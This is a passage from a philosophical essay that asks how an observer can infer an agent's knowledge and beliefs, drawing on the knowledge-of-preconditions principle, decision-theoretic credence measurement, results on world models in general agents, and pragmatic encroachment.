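- It therefore acts when the condition is false, which contradicts assumption 2.

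So whenever the agent acts, it knows that the condition holds. If the bank's machine, in every run, pays only customers who have enough money, and its local state determines when it pays, then whenever it pays, it knows that the customer has enough money. But an agent can know that the condition holds and not act. The machine may know that a customer has enough money and not pay her because she hasn't asked for any.

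A machine that pays everyone who asks shows why assumption 2 matters. It might go a whole day without a mistake if only customers with money happen to use it. But in other runs it pays people who have none, so its payments don't require a good balance and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Nor does the theorem apply to the courier who turns off every morning out of habit.

*Fire!* (2021) describes two practical uses of the principle. One can show that a program is faulty by finding a case in which an agent acts without the knowledge its task requires, and one can make a program fast by letting each agent act as soon as it has that knowledge. Moses describes a program he designed with two colleagues, in which agents that may fail agree on either 0 or 1. An agent chooses 0 when it knows that somebody started with 0, and chooses 1, roughly, when it knows that nobody knows of a 0. No other program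 for the task always decides at least as quickly as this one and sometimes more quickly.

Moses expects the principle to hold well beyond computing. If a jellyfish never stings its own flesh, the cell that fires the sting must know that it isn't touching the jellyfish. If a legal system jails only people who committed the crime, the judge or jury must know that the defendant committed it. The legal example shows how strong assumption 2 is. Real courts sometimes jail innocent people, so guilt is not a necessary condition for being jailed, and the theorem doesn't establish that a judge who jails a guilty defendant knows the defendant is guilty.

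### Two generals who never attack

Sometimes an agent's action requires another agent to act at the same time. Halpern and Moses discuss a well-known problem in which two generals are camped on opposite hills. The generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They have no plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

Suppose they nevertheless had a method that guaranteed a joint attack. General A would attack only if B was attacking, so by the principle A would have to know that B was attacking. Since they attack only together, B would attack only if A had this knowledge, so B would have to know that A knew. The same reasoning applies to B's knowledge, and it can be repeated without end. The attack would have to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so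 on.

But each message can add at most one level. When A's first message arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. If B replies, B doesn't know whether the reply has arrived. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough, so the generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

### When the condition only has to hold with high probability

In practice, people often accept a small risk of failure. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) study a version of the problem in which Alice and Bob should "fire" at the same time. Alice has a 0.5 probability of starting with an instruction to go, and neither may fire without it. When Alice fires, Bob must fire too with probability at least 0.95. The network loses each message independently with probability 0.1.

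Alice and Bob use the following method. If Alice has the instruction, she sends Bob two messages in the first round and fires in the third, whatever happens in between. If Bob receives at least one of her messages, he replies "Yes" in the second round and fires in the third. If he receives neither, he replies "No" and doesn't fire. Both of Alice's messages get lost with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so when Alice fires, Bob also fires with probability 0.99, which meets the requirement.

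When Alice fires, she can be in any of three local states:

| What Alice received | Probability, given that she fires | Her credence that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

If Alice receives "No", she is certain that Bob isn't firing, and she fires anyway. This happens in only 9 of every 1,000 runs in which she fires, so the method still works overall. But an observer who knew only that Alice succeeds 99% of the times she fires could not conclude, on a particular occasion, that she had any confidence of success.

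Her average credence is more informative:

0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99

This equals the probability that Bob fires when Alice does. Zamir and Moses prove that the two are equal whenever an independence assumption holds. "Credence" here means the probability, calculated from the model, that the required condition holds given the agent's local state. Alice doesn't have to calculate it or feel any particular degree of confidence.

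To see why the result holds, write A for the action, C for the condition, and s for a local state in which the agent sometimes acts. We can split the occasions on which the agent acts according to its local state at the time:

P(C | A) = the sum over all s of P(s | A) × P(C | A and s)

The independence condition is that, within any one local state, whether the agent acts makes no difference to the probability of C. We can then replace P(C | A and s) with P(C | s), which is the agent's credence in C when it is in state s. The right-hand side becomes the agent's average credence in C when it acts.

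Independence can fail when the agent chooses at random. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button, and let C be the proposition that it is not pressing the button. Before the toss, its credence in C is 0.5. The agent has only one local state, so its credence is still 0.5 whenever it presses the button, although C is never true then. Zamir and Moses show that independence holds if the local state fixes the action, as in Moses's original theorem. It also holds for random choices if everything up to the time of the action settles whether C is true.

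Zamir and Moses construct cases in which an agent meets the required probability on average, although its credence almost never reaches that figure when it acts. For instance, if the required probability is 0.95, an agent could act with credence 1 in 1% of runs and about 0.9495 in the other 99%. Its average credence would then be about 0.95.

The agent's credence can't fall far below the required probability very often, however. If the condition holds with probability at least 1 − e² when the agent acts, then the agent's credence is at least 1 − e with probability at least 1 − e. For a success rate of 0.99, e is 0.1, so the agent must have a credence of at least 0.9 on at least 90% of the occasions when it acts. Zamir and Moses call this "probably approximately" knowing that the condition holds. The result also suggests that Alice can improve her method by not firing when she receives "No".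 This raises the probability that Bob fires when she does from 0.99 to 0.99/0.991, or about 0.99899.

An observer can infer a high average credence only where the success rate is high. When the guard with the detector sets out to look, for example, his credence calculated this way is only about a third.

### Which histories belong in the model?

The principle has been proved, so anyone who accepts its assumptions must accept its conclusion. But the conclusion is about knowledge relative to a set of runs, and someone has to choose that set. In Moses's example, a message is sent at time 1 and arrives at time 2. In a model where messages always take exactly one step, the sender knows at time 2 that the message has arrived. In a model where messages sometimes get lost, the sender doesn't know this, even though the run can be the same in both models.

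The courier's road sign makes this problem more serious. Suppose the bridge is closed on two mornings, and the sign works on the first but has jammed on the second. The courier seems to know about the closure only on the first morning, but her local state is the same on both. In any model that contains both mornings, she therefore knows on both or on neither, so no single set of runs gives the usual answer for both. If the model also contains a morning when the sign has jammed and the bridge is open, she never knows. If we leave out every morning with a jammed sign, she knows when the sign works, but the model can't represent the second morning.

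The definition also makes agents unrealistically good at recognising their own ignorance. Whether an agent knows a proposition depends only on its local state, so an agent that doesn't know a proposition always knows that it doesn't. In the model with jammed signs, the courier knows that she doesn't know whether the bridge is closed, even though she feels certain that it is.

Adding a few unlikely runs to a model can remove much of what its agents know. Computer scientists call an agent "byzantine" if it may depart from its program in any way, for example by lying or by recording events that never happened. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) compares an agent that records such false events to a brain in a vat, and shows that once a model allows for these faults, no agent can ever know that an event has happened. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery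 in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) stresses that even agents that work perfectly lose this knowledge, whether or not any agent is actually faulty. This is because a working agent can't rule out that it is faulty itself.

Yet people do build reliable systems out of parts that may fail in these ways. Since a faulty agent may do anything, they require only agents that work properly to act only when the condition holds. Such an agent needs to know only that the condition holds if it is working properly. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar state, a belief that can be wrong because of the agent's own faults but not because others have misinformed it. Agents can reach this state by comparing reports. If at most two agents are faulty, for instance, and three different agents send the same message, at least one of them must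 be honest. *Communication Modalities* (2024) gives the general rule that one more sender than the largest possible number of faulty agents is enough.

This seems a reasonable way to deal with scepticism in engineering, where a designer can state how many faults a system has to survive. But an observer can't use it to decide which possibilities to ignore when nobody has stated such a limit.

### Knowing every consequence

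An agent knows a proposition if its local state rules out the proposition being false, however hard the proposition would be to work out. Agents therefore know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know, which philosophers and computer scientists call logical omniscience.

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention an adversary trying to break a code that depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. If she has seen the number, then by the definition she already knows its factors, because they are the same in every run. But the code is secure only because she can't find them in a reasonable time.

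Omniscience also makes the principle trivial in some of the cases where it would be most useful. Suppose a program prints "prime" only when its input is prime. By the principle, it knows that the input is prime when it prints the word. But it also knew this as soon as it received the input, before doing any arithmetic, and a program that received the same number and only ever printed "hello" would know it too. So the program's knowledge, in this sense, can't explain why it prints the right word. Moses recognises the gap between having information and using it, and points out that a designer must both get the necessary knowledge to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has it.

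Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to avoid omniscience. We can list what the agent knows. We can require the agent to be aware of something in order to know it. We can let the agent consider "impossible worlds", in which logical truths may be false. Or we can give the agent an algorithm that outputs "Yes", "No" or "?" for a question, and count the agent as knowing only what gets a "Yes". Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed this last option in *Algorithmic Knowledge*. It is the most natural one for the codebreaker, since her algorithm would output "?" for a question about the factors.

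In their most permissive forms, these four repairs can all represent an agent that knows whatever finite list of propositions you choose, so they impose no general laws on knowledge. The proof of the principle also fails under these repairs, because it assumed that if the agent doesn't know that the condition holds, there is an indistinguishable moment at which the condition is false. If an agent can also fail to know something because it hasn't worked it out, there may be no such moment. The agent could then act correctly in every run without knowing, in the new sense, that the condition holds.

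### What does a lamp switch know?

Moses applies the definition to a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, the lamp is unlit in every run, so the switch knows that the lamp is unlit. When the switch is on, it knows that the lamp is lit if the bulb, cord and plug work in every run of the model, but not if the bulb has burnt out in even one run. A thermostat would also have knowledge under this definition.

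Defenders of the definition don't accept this as a refutation, though most people would. They reply that they never meant to describe what goes on in an agent's mind. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) call it an external notion, for a designer reasoning about a system from outside. They point out that a process can't answer questions based on what it knows in this sense. They contrast their approach with an older one in artificial intelligence, which judges what a machine knows by what is stored in its data structures. Halpern and Moses think that different definitions suit different purposes, and that for some purposes it might be better to count a processor as knowing only what appears explicitly in its database.

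On this defence, the theorem is about information. An agent can't reliably perform an action only when a condition holds unless its local state carries the information that the condition holds. This is true of cash machines and jellyfish, and it is useful for designing cash machines. It doesn't follow that the agent believes anything, or could use the information for any other purpose. Following James Cargile's advice to give a defined notion its own name would have avoided some confusion here, although "has the information that" is much clearer than an invented verb such as "schmows".

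### One success by a trained program

Engineers who write a program for a cash machine can sometimes prove that it never pays a customer who doesn't have enough money, and then assumption 2 holds for the runs covered by the proof. A program that has learned from examples usually has no such proof. Suppose someone trains a program to act as Agent 1 in the network. In its first test, it receives "my value is 100" from Agent 2 and prints 100, which is correct.

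This establishes that 100 was the largest number and that the program printed it, but not that the program prints 100 only when 100 is the largest number. The program may have learned to print the larger of its own number and the first one to arrive, in which case it would also have printed 100 if Agent 3 had started with 150. We can't use the principle to conclude that the program knew the answer until we have ruled out such errors in every run in the model.

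More tests help, but they can't cover every run unless there are few enough to try them all. A program that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. The probabilistic version is usually more suitable for such a program. It also applies if the program chooses its output partly at random, because the largest number is settled before the program prints anything. If 100 is the largest number in 99% of the runs in which the program prints 100, then in at least 90% of those runs the program's local state makes it at least 90% probable that 100 is the largest.

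But these percentages depend on how often each kind of run occurs. If Agent 3 rarely had the largest number in the tests but often has it in use, the program may receive the same messages as before and be wrong most of the time.

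## What do an agent's choices show about what it takes to be true?

The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle lets an observer ignore what an agent wants, but only if he is sure that the agent never acts when the condition is false. Nobody can be sure of that about a courier. Decision theorists instead assume that she chooses sensibly given her wants and credences, and they work backwards from her choices. An observer can learn in this way what she takes to be true, though she may be wrong.

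### How sure is she that the bridge is closed?

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) measuring how strongly people believe something by the choices they make. He didn't think strength of feeling would work as a measure, because people feel very little about the things they take for granted.

Suppose that, compared with turning off, riding on to the bridge saves the courier 20 minutes if it is open and costs her 60 if it is closed. Write p for her credence that it is closed. If she cares only about time, the number of minutes she expects to save by riding on is

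20(1 − p) − 60p = 20 − 80p

This is negative when p is above 1/4. So if she turns off, her credence that the bridge is closed is at least 1/4, and she may still think it is probably open.

By contrast, if the courier who loves the river road would give up 20 minutes to take it, her turn shows nothing about what she believes. She turns off at any credence above zero, and at zero she doesn't mind which way she goes.

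An observer who knows what an agent wants can learn more by changing the stakes. Suppose she would save three hours by going on if the bridge is open, but lose one hour if it is closed. If she turns off, her credence that it is closed is at least 180/(180 + 60), or 3/4. The observer can calculate her exact credence from the saving at which she is indifferent between the routes. This requires her credence to stay the same as the stakes rise, whether or not she still knows that the bridge is closed.

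Not everything that people want comes in minutes, so Ramsey showed how to measure wants and credences together.

1. Find a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers outcome A to outcome B, but doesn't mind whether she gets A on heads and B on tails or the reverse. Her credence in heads must then be 1/2.
2. Use the coin to compare outcomes. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. Enough comparisons of this kind produce a scale of utility.
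3. To measure her credence in some other proposition P, find outcomes for which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and getting A if P is true and C if it is false. Her credence in P is then (B − C)/(A − C), where the letters stand for utilities.

Ramsey never worked out all the details of his theory. He compared doing so to calculating a result to seven decimal places when it was only valid to two. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, partly blames the missing details for the theory's neglect, and thinks the theory is in some ways better than later ones.

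Ramsey also stopped treating the numbers as measures of a psychological quantity. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, he treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. On this reading, a credence of 0.9 describes how the courier's choices fit together, and nothing in her head need correspond to the number.

### When it isn't worth checking

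Suppose the courier's credence that the bridge is closed is 0.9, and she can phone the depot to find out for certain. She will turn off if she doesn't phone. She thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the depot will tell her the bridge is open, which would save her 20 minutes. The call is therefore worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes to her, though it would be worth nothing if her credence were 1. She should make the call if it takes less than 2 minutes.

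The same calculation for other credences gives:

| Credence that the bridge is closed | Most time she should spend on checking |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 minutes |
| 0.5 | 10 minutes |
| 0.9 | 2 minutes |
| 0.99 | 12 seconds |
| 1 | None |

Without a check, she could reasonably turn off at every credence in the table, so the turn alone doesn't show which one she has. But if she turns off and also refuses a check that would take 12 seconds, her credence must be at least 0.99. She needs only enough doubt about the bridge to make riding on a bad gamble in order to turn off, but to refuse the check as well, she must be so sure of the closure that removing her remaining doubt isn't worth 12 seconds. Refusing the check isn't enough evidence by itself, because a courier who is almost certain that the bridge is open would also refuse it and then ride on.

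Ramsey described a test like this himself. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road that he thinks is right, and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The further he would walk to ask, the less confident he is. If he would just be willing to make the walk, his credence that he is on the right road is

1 − (cost of the walk)/(advantage of the right road over the wrong one)

The courier loses 20 minutes if she turns off by mistake. If she would spend at most 2 minutes checking, her credence that she is right to turn off is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

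But she must also trust the check. Suppose she could ask a passer-by, who is right 90% of the time, whether the bridge is open. If he says it is, her credence that it is closed should fall from 0.9 to 0.5. That is still above 1/4, so she should turn off anyway. Since nothing he could say would change her route, asking him is not worth any of her time, even though she is far from certain. He would have to be right more than about 96% of the time for his answer to change her route.

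The test depends on her wants, just as the turn did. A courier who values the other road at 20 minutes has nothing to gain from checking, whatever her credence, and one who turns off out of habit may never think to check.

### From credence to belief

People usually say that the courier believes the bridge is closed, without giving a number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an example of the reasoning they often use. Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party, so we infer that he believes she will be there and expect him to stay away.

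Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) uses this connection to define belief. To believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if P and one's other beliefs were true. By this definition, a courier who turns off after reading an outdated closure notice believes that the bridge is closed, because turning off would get her to her destination sooner if it were.

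Stalnaker defines desire similarly, by what the agent would bring about if her beliefs were true. We therefore have to attribute beliefs and desires together, and any single action fits many combinations of them. Observing more of her dispositions rules out some combinations, but it doesn't help with sums, because seven plus five is twelve in every possible situation. Stalnaker's definition of belief thus implies that everyone believes every mathematical truth, and he tried to explain mathematical ignorance as ignorance of what sentences express.

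Economists have a more exact definition, which uses an idea from the American statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage calls an event null for an agent if she doesn't care what she would get if it happened. More precisely, E is null if, for any outcomes x and y and any arrangement h for the case where E doesn't happen, she is indifferent between

- x if E happens, and h otherwise; and
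- y if E happens, and h otherwise.

Morris (1996), in *The logic of belief and belief change*, used preferences to derive the logical properties of belief, as Savage had used them to derive probabilities. On this approach, an agent believes E if the event that E is false is null for her. So the courier believes that the bridge is closed if her preferences don't depend on what would happen to her if it were open. Asheim and Sovik (2003) credit Morris with observing that this definition doesn't need subjective probabilities.

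For example, suppose a courier believes that the bridge is closed and, separately, that the ferry is running. Suppose also that two bets differ only in what she would get if at least one of these beliefs were false. We can turn the first bet into the second by changing the payments for an open bridge, then the remaining payments for a ferry that isn't running. She is indifferent to each change. If indifference carries over from one change to the next, she is indifferent between the two bets, and so she believes the single claim that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running.

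If belief is defined as high credence, an agent can believe each of two propositions without believing their conjunction. For example, if her credence in each is 0.95 and they are independent, her credence in the conjunction is only about 0.90. Morris's definition avoids this, but it makes her logically omniscient, as the computer scientists' definition of knowledge did.

Morris's definition of belief is also very demanding. If she believes in this sense that the bridge is closed, she should accept a bet in which she wins a penny if she is right and loses her house if she is wrong. Few people would. Some models of belief include an agent who would accept this bet but who still prefers, between two otherwise equally good bets, the one that pays a little more if the bridge is open. The possibility that the bridge is open is not null for her, so by Morris's definition she doesn't believe that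 it is closed, even though she would bet that it is closed however much she stood to lose.

### Two sets of beliefs behind the same choices

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) discusses an objection that the economist Robert Aumann raised in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. He is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. Suppose a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets on the result.

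Mr Smith thinks that the chances are even. But he would enjoy money only half as much if his wife died, so a pound is worth 4 units of utility to him if she lives and 2 if she dies. Another man thinks that she has a 2/3 chance, and a pound is worth 3 units to him either way. The two men value a pound on each result as follows:

| | Mr Smith | The other man |
|---|---|---|
| A pound if she lives | 1/2 × 4 = 2 | 2/3 × 3 = 2 |
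| A pound if she dies | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 |

They therefore choose the same bets. Savage's method assumes that money is worth the same whatever happens, so it gives both men a credence of 2/3 that she will live. That credence is wrong for Mr Smith, but his bets don't reveal the error, because they satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

Choices depend on the product of credence and utility, so an observer can always raise one, lower the other, and still explain the same choices. The observer could attribute to Mr Smith a credence of only 1/100 that his wife will live, by supposing that money would be worth about 200 times as much to him if she lived. Ramsey's method has the same problem, because it assumes that an outcome such as having £10 is equally good whether or not P is true.

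Suppose instead that Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that no amount of money would matter to him. His preferences then don't depend on what he would get if she died, so her death is a null event. By Morris's definition he believes that she will live, although he still thinks that the chances are even. He would bet everything on her survival, and he wouldn't pay a penny to improve his bets by first learning whether she will live. Refusing cheap information therefore isn't reliable evidence of certainty either, unless we know that the agent would care about being wrong.

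Sometimes an observer can tell from an agent's bets that something is wrong. Suppose Mr Smith's utility for a sum of money is its square root if his wife dies and the sum itself if she lives. He can bet that she dies, which he gives a probability of 1/2, or that she lives and he draws the one red card out of five, which he gives a probability of 1/10. If the prize is £100, the bets have expected utilities of 5 and 10, so he prefers the second. If the prize is £9, they have expected utilities of 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. Judging by his bets, he seems to change his mind about which event is more likely when only the prize changes, and Savage's axioms rule out this pattern.

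Baccelli concludes that, without assumptions about utility, choices establish only that an agent gives some positive probability to any event that isn't null. If the courier pays to check whether the bridge is open, her choice can therefore show that she hasn't completely ruled out its being open, but without such assumptions no choice can show that she has ruled it out.

### Separating beliefs from wants

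Changing the prize sometimes solves the problem. If we paid the courier in vouchers for a café on the far side of the bridge, she would ignore any she could win only if the bridge were closed, because she couldn't use them, and we might conclude that she believed it was open. Paying her in cash would avoid this. Mr Smith's case is harder because his wife's death would change the value of almost anything we could offer him.

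Suppose we ask him to imagine that a coin toss will decide whether his wife lives, and he says he would then be indifferent between £10 if she lives and £20 if she dies. The imagined chances are even, so a pound must be worth twice as much to him if she lives. He makes the same trade in his real bets, so he must really think the chances are even. The other man would trade £10 for £10 at imagined even chances, so the same real bets imply that his credence that the wife will live is 2/3.

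Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a method like this in 1983. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, adapted it to a wider range of prizes. But according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 method relies on an arbitrary choice of the imagined probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a unique credence. Karni and Schmeidler first designed another method that does guarantee one. It asks the agent to rank lotteries over complete situations, such as "his wife dies and he has £20", with many different probabilities.

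Nobody can offer Mr Smith a lottery over his wife's life, so we have to rely on what he says he would prefer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices in this way. That is a significant concession, since the point of using bets was to avoid relying on what people say. But we ask him only about what he wants and still infer what he believes from his bets. This could help with someone like Albert, the quiz contestant who thinks he is only guessing, since he may be a better judge of his wants than of his beliefs.

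*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) analyses the special case of agents who can influence the events they bet on. Such influence can make a bet unreliable as evidence of belief, since a courier who has bet that she will be late can dawdle. But it can also provide evidence that ordinary bets don't. If Mr Smith would pay a certain sum for a treatment that raises his wife's chance of survival by a known amount, we learn something about how much he values her survival. Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* rejects two views that many decision theorists hold: that the problem can be solved only when agents have such influence, and that it is equally serious for every model of belief.

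### Recovering a model from a machine's choices

An observer who gives a machine its goals doesn't have to discover its wants in this way, provided that it actually pursues them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an observer can then use the machine's choices to work out how its environment behaves. They assume that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and never changes.
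- The agent can see the current state. Its policy fixes one action for each history and goal.
- For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The depth is the number of steps that the goal lists, as in "reach the depot, then cross the bridge, then come back".

Suppose that whenever a robot courier rides up to a lifting bridge, it has a 0.7 probability of getting straight across. We want to recover this number from the robot's choices. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

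- press button A, then ride up to the bridge ten times and get straight across at most r times; or
- press button B, then ride up to the bridge ten times and get straight across more than r times.

The best policy is to press the button for the more likely result. The probability of getting across at most 6 times is about 0.35, and at most 7 times about 0.62, so the robot should press B when r is 6 and A when r is 7. If we try every value of r and the robot switches at 7, then the probability of getting across is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 rides instead of ten, a switch at 70 would place it between about 0.694 and 0.704. We need only the robot's first action for each goal, so it never has to go near the bridge while we are asking.

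Like the courier's turn, each press tells us only that one option is at least as good as another. We get a precise answer by combining many such comparisons. The theorem also covers agents that sometimes choose badly. If P is the true probability of some transition, and n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, the error in our estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

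For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this bound on the error is about 0.07. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success reveals P to within about 0.065 if it maintains that standard to a depth of 1,001. But the bound is loose for rare events. If P is 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be nearly 0.005, almost five times P, so a very competent agent can still be badly wrong about how often rare things happen.

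The bound also allows for some mistakes about what the robot wants. Suppose it likes button A and values success by that route twice as much. With ten rides it would switch at 6 instead of 7, and we would underestimate the probability. With 100 rides it would switch at 68 instead of 70, a much smaller error. In longer tasks, one option soon becomes so much more likely than the other that a mild preference for a button makes no difference. We can't find out what Mr Smith believes this way, because his wife will have only one operation.

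The result depends on long tasks. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent only pursues goals for the very next step, its choices needn't reveal anything about how likely any transition is. A robot that has to cross a river in one step, by bridge or by ferry, only needs to know which is more likely to work. It would choose the bridge whether the chances of success were 0.7 for the bridge and 0.6 for the ferry, or 0.99 and 0.01.

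Real agents rarely meet a standard of competence for every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents that fell short. They generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, although the test environment was very small.

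*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that even an agent that chooses partly at random must learn its environment, as long as δ is below 1/2. The limit makes sense because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between A and B would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, and we could infer nothing about the bridge from its choices. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can see only part of their environment, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

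Savage's method attributes beliefs and utilities to an agent whether or not the beliefs are accurate. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the probabilities they recover are approximately true. If we assume only that the agent chooses well by the standards of its own model, the same calculation recovers that model, true or not. Suppose the robot switches at 7 when its real chance of getting across is 0.4. The robot is either a poor planner or a good planner that is wrong about the bridge, and we can't tell which from the button presses alone. The method can also miss information that an agent has but uses badly.

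The theorem is about how an environment behaves in general, but a courier who knows that the bridge is closed today knows something more specific. In the original version, the agent can see the current state, so it never has to work out whether the bridge is closed. Richens and colleagues also say that their result doesn't show that an agent uses a model to plan, or support deeper claims about what it knows. A robot that just stored the correct button for each value of r would pass the test. An observer could calculate the 0.7 from its stored answers, but the robot might have no way to use that number for anything else.

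## Is knowing a proposition the same as being entitled to act on it?

A courier's choices can reveal how confident she is that a bridge is closed, but her confidence may come from a hunch. If she takes a detour on a hunch and arrives late because the bridge was open, her manager might say, "You shouldn't have taken the detour, because you didn't know the bridge was closed." He probably wouldn't mention how confident she was. Some philosophers think that such remarks are literally correct, and that an agent is entitled to act on a proposition only if she knows it. If knowing a proposition is also enough to entitle her to act on it, an observer could find out what she knows by working out what she is entitled to act on.

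### Selling a lottery ticket for a cent

Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, discuss someone who has a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 first prize. When he is offered one cent for it, he reasons that he will lose, so the ticket will bring him nothing, so he should take the cent. This is absurd, since the ticket is worth about 50 cents on average. But his premise that he will lose has a probability of 0.9999, and the rest of his reasoning follows from it. Hawthorne and Stanley say he can't rely on the premise because he doesn't know it.

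They propose the following principle:

When an agent's choice depends on P, it is appropriate for her to treat P as a reason for acting if and only if she knows P.

A choice depends on P when the best option if P is true differs from the best option if P is false. Without this restriction, the courier's knowledge that Vienna is the capital of Austria would entitle her to treat that fact as a reason for turning off.

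The principle is about reasons, so an agent can do the right thing and still break it. Suppose the offer is five dollars for a ticket worth two dollars on average. The owner should sell, but "I will lose" is still a bad reason for selling. An observer who sees only the sale can't tell whether that was his reason.

Hawthorne and Stanley use other examples to argue that nothing weaker than knowledge entitles someone to act on a proposition. A master chef tells his assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. If the assistant takes it out without knowing whether it is done, the chef can complain even if the cake is done, so a true belief isn't enough. Hannah's husband goes missing in a war, and after five years she reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. When he comes home, he can complain that she didn't know he was dead, so a justified belief isn't enough either.

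But Hannah's belief was false, and the assistant's was unjustified. Neither case separates knowledge from justified true belief, so we need a Gettier case. Suppose the assistant relies on a timer that broke last week and happens to ring just as the cake is done. He doesn't know that the cake is done, but few chefs would blame him. Hawthorne and Stanley say that someone with every reason to think he knows has an excuse for breaking the rule, and that an excusable breach is not a counterexample. That is fair, but this case doesn't support their rule either, and they need support from cases of this kind.

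### The train to Foxboro

Fantl and McGrath (2002) compare two travellers at a station in Boston in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*. One is going to Providence for a relaxing holiday and mildly hopes for an express. A stranger tells him that the train makes all the little stops, including Foxboro, and says he was told this when he bought his ticket. It seems that the traveller now knows that the train stops in Foxboro. The other traveller must get to Foxboro or his career will suffer. He overhears the conversation and so has the same evidence, but it seems that he doesn't know that the train stops there and should go and ask.

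Fantl and McGrath don't rest their case on these reactions. They start from an argument about any agent S and action A:

1. S knows P.
2. S knows that if P is true, A is the best thing she can do in light of all her goals.
3. So S knows that A is the best thing she can do.
4. So it is rational for S to do A.

The step to 3 is an instance of closure, which Dretske and Nozick would not accept without restriction. The step to 4 is hard to reject, because "I know that boarding is the best thing I can do, but I'd better not board" sounds incoherent. Fantl and McGrath set aside cases in which the action might affect whether P is true, such as one where the train's conductor hates you and will skip Foxboro only if you are on board.

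Agents often don't know which option is best even if P is true. In the card game Hearts, a player who has the ace and the two of diamonds should usually get rid of the ace when someone leads diamonds early on, although this can go wrong. Once she knows that someone has led diamonds, she should prefer to play the ace. Fantl and McGrath therefore generalise the argument to preferences:

A person knows a proposition P only if, for any two options, supposing that P is true would not change whether it is rational for her to prefer one to the other.

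The holidaymaker meets this condition because boarding without asking is better for him both on the supposition that the train stops in Foxboro and in fact. The traveller whose career is at risk doesn't meet it, because asking is a waste of time if we suppose the train stops there, but in fact he ought to ask.

Suppose that asking costs the equivalent of one minute and settles the question. It is then worth asking if the probability of a mistake, multiplied by its cost in minutes, is greater than 1. So to know that the train stops in Foxboro, a traveller's credence, if it fits his evidence, must be at least

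1 − (cost of asking)/(cost of a mistake)

| Cost of a mistake | Credence needed |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.9 |
| 100 minutes | 0.99 |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.9999 |

Ramsey used the same formula for his traveller at the crossroads, but he inferred the traveller's credence from the longest walk the traveller would make. Here the costs determine how much credence knowledge requires.

The view that practical matters such as stakes affect whether someone knows has the name "pragmatic encroachment", from a phrase of Jonathan Kvanvig's. Fantl and McGrath, in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, argue for it as follows:

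1. S knows P only if it is rational for S to act as if P.
2. People can know things without having the best possible justification for them.
3. If S's justification isn't the best possible, higher stakes can make it irrational for her to act as if P, even though her evidence stays the same.
4. So two people can have equally good evidence for the same truth when only one of them is in a position to know it.

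Suppose you remember parking legally on a quiet street. Then you hear that the police are about to issue tickets there for the first time. Your memory is as good as before, but now it may be worth going to check.

Someone who wants to keep stakes out of knowledge can reject premise 2 and say that we know only what we could rely on at any stakes. But hardly anyone would then know where their car is, or which day the bins go out. The alternative is to reject premise 1. Fantl and McGrath support that premise by pointing to how people defend and criticise actions. A man who drives home without buying yams for Thanksgiving dinner says, "I know we have them at home." When Sue misses work to make sure her father's air conditioner is on, her father tells her that she knew he would turn it on. These remarks would be poor reasons if knowing something didn't make it rational to act on it.

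### Two tolls and a certain conclusion

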